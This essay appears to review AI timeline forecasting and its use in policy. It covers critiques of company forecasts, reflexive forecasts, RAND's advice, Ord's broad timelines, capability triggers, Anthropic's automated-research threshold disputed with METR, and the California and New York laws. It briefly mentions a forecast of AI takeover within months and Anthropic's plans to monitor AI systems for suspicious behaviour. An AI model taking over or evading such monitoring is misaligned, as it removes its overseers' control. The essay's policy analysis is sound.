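In September, Anthropic published a graph of how far AI had automated the company's research tasks. Narayanan replied that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, speeding up progress or causing an intelligence explosion. Five days after METR's assessment, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take self-improvement seriously and plan to regularly repeat the open-ended research test that AI agents failed in July.

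Narayanan and Kapoor still expect slow economic change, but they treat self-improvement as a possible exception worth measuring. The comparison with electricity can't show how likely that exception is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, grants that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but disputes that this is the most important question, since AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

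### Who benefits from an early date

Other critics ask whose interests the forecasts serve. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of inevitable superintelligence gives power to the companies building it. By warning of catastrophe, their leaders present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and so justify enormous investment and light regulation. Meanwhile, politicians pay less attention to present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers and automatically fires those who fall behind.

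O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast of AGI in five to twenty years is especially convenient because it puts AGI near enough to justify investing now but far enough away to postpone accountability. People have been making similar promises since the mid-20th century.

O'Sullivan's point about the moving window fits older predictions better than recent ones. If forecasts only slipped forward, the expected wait would stay about the same. But in the AI Impacts surveys, it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, and Cotra's median went from 30 years away in 2020 to 18 in 2022. Some people also now give dates only one or two years away, which are too close to postpone accountability for long.

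Company leaders clearly have something to gain. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic planned to go public on 18 November, less than two weeks after METR published its assessment, and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

A motive for making a forecast makes it less informative, but doesn't make it false. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within two years, and that a chief executive would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the announcement should raise the policymaker's estimate only slightly, to about 33%.

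In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes it. This origin may explain why people find the singularity appealing, but it is not evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics, notes that many people outside the AI companies also expect superintelligence soon, including some with impressive forecasting records. A scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. According to Todd, company leaders' forecasts have recently been only slightly too optimistic. If so, a policymaker who ignored those forecasts because of the leaders' motives would have done worse than one who allowed for some delay.

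Critics of the AI industry make forecasts too. In *AI will not "launch" again* (September 2026), Bryson complained of "industry-facilitating nonsense" and predicted that AI would not "launch" in the next six months. She didn't define a launch, so her forecast will be as hard to score as many of the industry's own.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. O'Sullivan describes how this can happen with AGI. Investors fund companies because AGI seems near, researchers move to those companies, and other approaches to AI lose money and researchers. The forecast then comes true partly because people believed it.

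Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 at current levels of investment, and a famous forecast of "AGI by 2030" attracts enough extra money to raise this to 50%. If AGI arrives by then, the forecaster will get credit for foresight, even though the forecast itself made that outcome more likely.

A warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes the forecast hard to judge afterward. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until AI was safer. If governments agree to a pause and no takeover happens, his forecast may look foolish even if the pause prevented the takeover.

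When governments act to prevent a predicted danger, the outcome may not show whether the prediction was right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a dangerous kind of AI by the end of 2027 if development continues as it is, and 10% if governments slow it. Governments do so, and the dangerous AI doesn't appear. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 10% forecast scores 0.01, and the 60% forecast can't be scored because its condition wasn't met. A sceptic who gave 10% whatever governments did would also score 0.01, so the result can't show which of them was right about the danger without a slowdown.

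Some forecasters also directly influence the outcome. Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting to expect rapid change. In issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he wrote that the early stages of the singularity had begun, and described himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. His part in developing AI makes him well informed, but it also means he isn't a neutral observer.

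Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay argued that reflexivity is a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on people, so scientists can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it, then judge whether an attempt is worthwhile. For climate change, they can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to reduce emissions. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of business. The reader concluded that probabilities are entirely useless for existential risk from AI.

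The conclusion that such forecasts are too unreliable for policy is too strong when applied to dates. The AI Futures Project says its 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, which makes it a usable, if imprecise, baseline. A government considering a slowdown could ask forecasters for two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it. The decision depends on the difference between them, although events can test only one of the two.

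## Rules triggered by measured capability instead of a date

RAND's review also recommends asking how a policy would change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is of little use to a decision-maker who doesn't know whether a given action would change that chance. They also advise governments not to plan around a single predicted year. A government can instead decide now what it will do when AI reaches a certain level of capability, and act when it observes a chosen event or measurement, called a trigger.

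### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues consider AI forecasting immature. The field has few scored forecasts, its benchmarks become obsolete within a couple of years, outsiders can't see what the newest models can do, and no independent group routinely tests the most influential forecasting models. They therefore replace the question of when AGI will arrive with "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?"

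The review matches different policies to different kinds of evidence:

- Investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about dates.
- Safety and security measures should follow what AI can do, and whether that changes an existing risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.
- Help for workers can follow observed effects on the labour market, such as job losses.

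The advice about workers is the most doubtful of these. Waiting for job losses before acting is reasonable if they build up over a decade, but retraining programmes take years to set up and could come too late if the losses are faster.

In weighing early action against late action, Sarma and colleagues lean towards preparing for the harder scenarios, because the resulting tools are often useful in easier ones too. For example, a government team that can test AI models will be useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048. This is less true of restrictions on development, whose downsides grow the longer they last. Sarma and colleagues also accept that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, AGI may arrive before much of the recommended preparation is finished, which the review gives as a reason to hurry.

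Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the review's text from the researchers' outlines, and people checked and revised the drafts. Some drafts cited papers that don't exist or overstated how confident a source was. Sarma and colleagues verified every citation and saw no sign that the errors favoured one side, but they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. This is a reason to rely more on the review's arguments, which readers can check, than on its ratings of each method.

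### Ord's case for broad timelines

Better forecasting may not settle the date in time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years. Well-informed people from different fields disagree, and nobody has good grounds for being nearly certain that the others are wrong. Many of these experts give wide ranges themselves.

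Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides it by American presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that such AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current | 28% |
| Next | 35% |
| The one after | 13% |
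| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

Ord expects policymakers to make two mistakes with a forecast like this. They may treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they prefer. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but a crude response.

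He recommends extra preparation for an early arrival of transformative AI, because the world will be least ready then. He also defends slow projects, such as writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within those five years at about one in five, so the book would probably still be in time.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason for a wide range of forecast dates, but the range should move when new evidence arrives. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and his colleagues assigned much more probability to 2027. Someone who gives equal weight to every expert's most recent published forecast will be slow to react, because some of those forecasts are older than the evidence.

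### When a more precise date would change a decision

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of *L* if a dangerous capability arrives within three years. The safeguard is worth building if the probability of arrival multiplied by *L* is more than 1. One forecaster puts that probability at 10%, which is Ord's figure for transformative AI within three years, and another puts it at 50%.

If the loss *L* is 20, the safeguard saves an expected 2 under the lower forecast and 10 under the higher one, so both forecasters would build it. If *L* is 5, it saves 0.5 or 2.5, and only the forecaster with the higher forecast would build it. They disagree only when *L* is between 2 and 10. Outside that range, a government gains nothing by finding out which forecaster is right.

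Even inside that range, learning which forecaster is right may not be worth much. Suppose *L* is 5 and a government thinks that each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Its own probability is then 30%, so it expects the safeguard to save 1.5 and builds it. If the government could learn for certain which forecaster was right, it would have a 50% chance of finding that it shouldn't build the safeguard, and not building it would save 0.5. Perfect forecasting research would therefore be worth 0.25, a quarter of the cost of the safeguard.

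Brundage (2022), who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* that a more precise date would change few real decisions. He thought governments and companies needed better risk assessment, safety research, competent staff and serious regulation as quickly as possible in any case. He had also seen how little an accurate forecast could help. He and his colleagues were confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but they still had to wait for each system before they could study its particular risks.

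Brundage connects this with a dilemma described by David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. People know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, it is harder to change. Collingridge proposed regulating in small, reversible steps and adjusting them as people learn. A forecast can supply some of the missing knowledge early, but Brundage thinks it can't supply the details.

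Brundage allowed for exceptions. He thought someone who expects AGI in one year should behave differently from someone who expects it in a hundred. A reader pointed out that some projects could absorb billions of dollars, so doubling the probability of early AGI might justify doubling the spending. Brundage agreed that this was a good counterexample.

Those exceptions matter more now than they did in 2022. Serious forecasts of AGI or automated AI research range from 2027 to 2050, and a plan that takes five years makes sense for 2050 but not for 2027. Governments are also considering burdensome policies, such as an international deal to postpone superintelligence. Brundage's argument still holds for measures that impose little burden and that governments should take anyway.

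Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further than Brundage. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. She has seen people abandon projects that might not have peaked until 2029 in favor of quicker but worse ones. She advocates an indefinite pause on developing more advanced models until it is safe to continue, which she argues makes sense in a wide range of scenarios.

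Some of Elmore's readers objected that a pause campaign does depend on timing. They argued that campaigners need to know which administration will make the important decisions, and that asking for a pause too early may make it harder to get one when it matters most. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign so precisely, and that people will be more likely to support a pause after an alarming incident if they have already heard of the idea. Leicht similarly argues for preparing before a policy window opens.

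But Elmore's position also depends on a forecast that the danger is near, though not on an exact year, because she justifies the pause by saying that the risk is too high and too close. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 would disagree about "too close". In that person's view, an indefinite pause that starts today would give up many years of benefits from AI before the danger it was meant to prevent.

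### What the simple calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the safeguard works perfectly, does no harm and is ready immediately. The table shows the results under different assumptions for a loss of 20. The row on lead time assumes that the capability is equally likely to arrive at any point in the three years, so a safeguard that takes two years to build helps in only a third of the cases.

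| Change | Probability needed to justify building | Who builds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Both forecasters |
| The safeguard prevents only a quarter of the loss | 20% | Only the 50% forecaster |
| The safeguard also does harm worth 2 | 15% | Only the 50% forecaster |
| The safeguard takes two years to build | 15% | Only the 50% forecaster |
| All three | 180% | Neither |

Each realistic complication makes the forecasters disagree again, and all three together make the safeguard worthless even if the capability is certain to arrive. Large losses therefore make the date irrelevant only if the policy would also work. Someone who is sure that the capability will arrive within a year should not pay for a safeguard that takes two years to put in place, unless it would also prevent later losses.

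The calculation also leaves out whether a policy or a loss can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government has a reason to act early when it can undo the policy but not the loss, and a reason to wait for better information when it can't undo the policy.

Under a trigger rule, the government builds the safeguard only when a test shows that the capability is close. If the test never gives a false alarm, the government pays for the safeguard only if the capability is coming. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost, assuming that there are no false alarms and that 90% of warnings leave enough time to build the safeguard.

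| Loss | Forecast | Build now | Wait for the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 10% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 50% | 9 | 8.5 |

When the loss is 5, the forecasters disagree about whether to build now, but both do best by waiting for the trigger. The strongest argument for triggers is that people with very different timelines can agree on the same rule. When the loss is 20, the second forecaster would rather build now than accept a one-in-ten chance that the warning comes too late. If the warning came too late half the time, both would build now.

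### How early a trigger has to be

A capability trigger gives enough warning only if it is set far enough below the dangerous level, and how far depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the danger begins when AI can complete tasks of a certain length. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will double about 2.6 times in those 18 months, so the trigger should be set at about a sixth of the dangerous length. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times, so the trigger should be set at one thirty-second of the dangerous length.

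A government that needed 18 months' warning and set its trigger at a sixth of the dangerous task length would get only about nine months if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months. The government would still need a good forecast of the growth rate, though not of the year in which the danger arrives. The growth rate is also the number that matters most in forecasts based on computing power and task length.

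Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for rethinking plans that assume AGI is far away: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. A government would have to settle several details before it could use either trigger, even though both look concrete.

In November 2026, the best models could reportedly complete tasks one working week long, so a two-week threshold is one doubling beyond that. If that figure refers to a 50% success rate and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach two weeks around March 2027. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, as it was for GPT-5, AI would reach two weeks at 80% around November 2027. The choice of success rate alone would then move the trigger by about eight months.

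The measurement also gets less reliable as AI approaches the trigger. Two working weeks is 80 hours, but in May METR called its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues have used since then only partly solve this problem.

The trigger for automated research is even harder to define. Suppose researchers used to spend 60% of their time writing code, and AI now writes all of it. By their old use of time, AI has automated 60% of the work, and the trigger has been reached. But the researchers now spend all their time on the other 40%, so in a survey of their current work, the automated share would be zero. They might be working up to 2.5 times as fast, or hardly any faster if they are still waiting for experiments to finish.

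Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect indicators frequently, because annual assessments would be too slow. In late 2025, for example, four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days. A government would have to decide how many indicators must agree before it acts. Suppose each of three independent indicators detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the government acts on any one of them, it will detect 99% of real dangers but have a 27% chance of a false alarm. If it requires two to agree, it will detect 90%, with a 3% chance of a false alarm. Real indicators would do worse, because many of them measure the same models with similar tests.

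### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic already has a trigger of this kind, in a policy that Anthropic describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline pace. This doubling has several conditions:

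- The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or computing power is not enough.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.
- Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it.

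This is much more precise than "when AGI arrives", but it still requires difficult judgements. For example, nobody can directly observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

METR had already criticised how Anthropic assessed automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report had not shown this. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

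In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain about the pace in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes a central estimate that AI was multiplying the pace by just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

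METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

The dispute was partly about whether an indicator that implied a factor of 1.97 should count as two. The difference is far too small to matter for safety, but any rule with a cut-off will produce cases like this. It helps to decide in advance what to do when the measurement is uncertain. METR's later estimate of the acceleration, for example, had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate would not trigger a rule to act once Anthropic is confident that progress has doubled, but it would require immediate action under a rule to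 act unless Anthropic is confident that progress has not doubled.

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's review. Zinner traces the change through the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that found its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The assessment doesn't contradict the announcement, because it covered only that model and not the company's overall progress.

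Anthropic had a good reason to include expected progress in the rule. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waits for clear results will act late. But including expected progress also means that Anthropic met its threshold by making a forecast. The company has not said which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR couldn't supply these details because of Anthropic's redactions.

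A company can forecast its own next models much more easily than it can forecast AGI. It can already test early versions, and it will know within months whether it was right. Outsiders could judge how good these forecasts are if Anthropic published them after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, do ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone. If meeting the threshold did require a pause, the company would have a much stronger financial reason to conclude that the pace of progress hadn't quite doubled.

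For this reason, the company that has to act on a measurement should not be the only one making it. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to fund testing outside the laboratories. They also want the laboratories to use a standard method to track how far AI automates their research, but expect each company to be reluctant to publish its figures if its competitors don't. The outside evaluators in Amodei's proposed law could help with this.

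### Two state laws that don't depend on a date

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid most of these disputes because they apply to large developers regardless of what their models can do. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares some of the two laws' requirements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million |
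| Safety framework | Developer must publish one | Developer must publish one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

The duties are the same whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050. If AI progress is slow, companies will have spent some money on paperwork, and if it is fast, officials will already have the companies' published safety plans and a way to receive incident reports. The laws are therefore close to the small, reversible steps that Collingridge recommended. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would be more useful in a fast-moving incident, though a company may not know much about what happened by then.

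These laws mostly require companies to disclose information. They don't require a company to stop developing a model when it reaches a particular capability. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses the thresholds and what to do when a model reaches them. A developer must follow its published framework, though it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

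A rule based on a developer's size avoids arguments about what the developer's models can do, but it can miss developers of dangerous models. A well-funded laboratory with no products could build such a model while its revenue was far below $500 million.

SB 53 also applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, a developer could match such a model two years later with about a ninth of the operations, well below the limit. The law partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update its definitions. To recommend a new limit, the department will have to estimate how much more efficient algorithms will become before the legislature next changes the limit.
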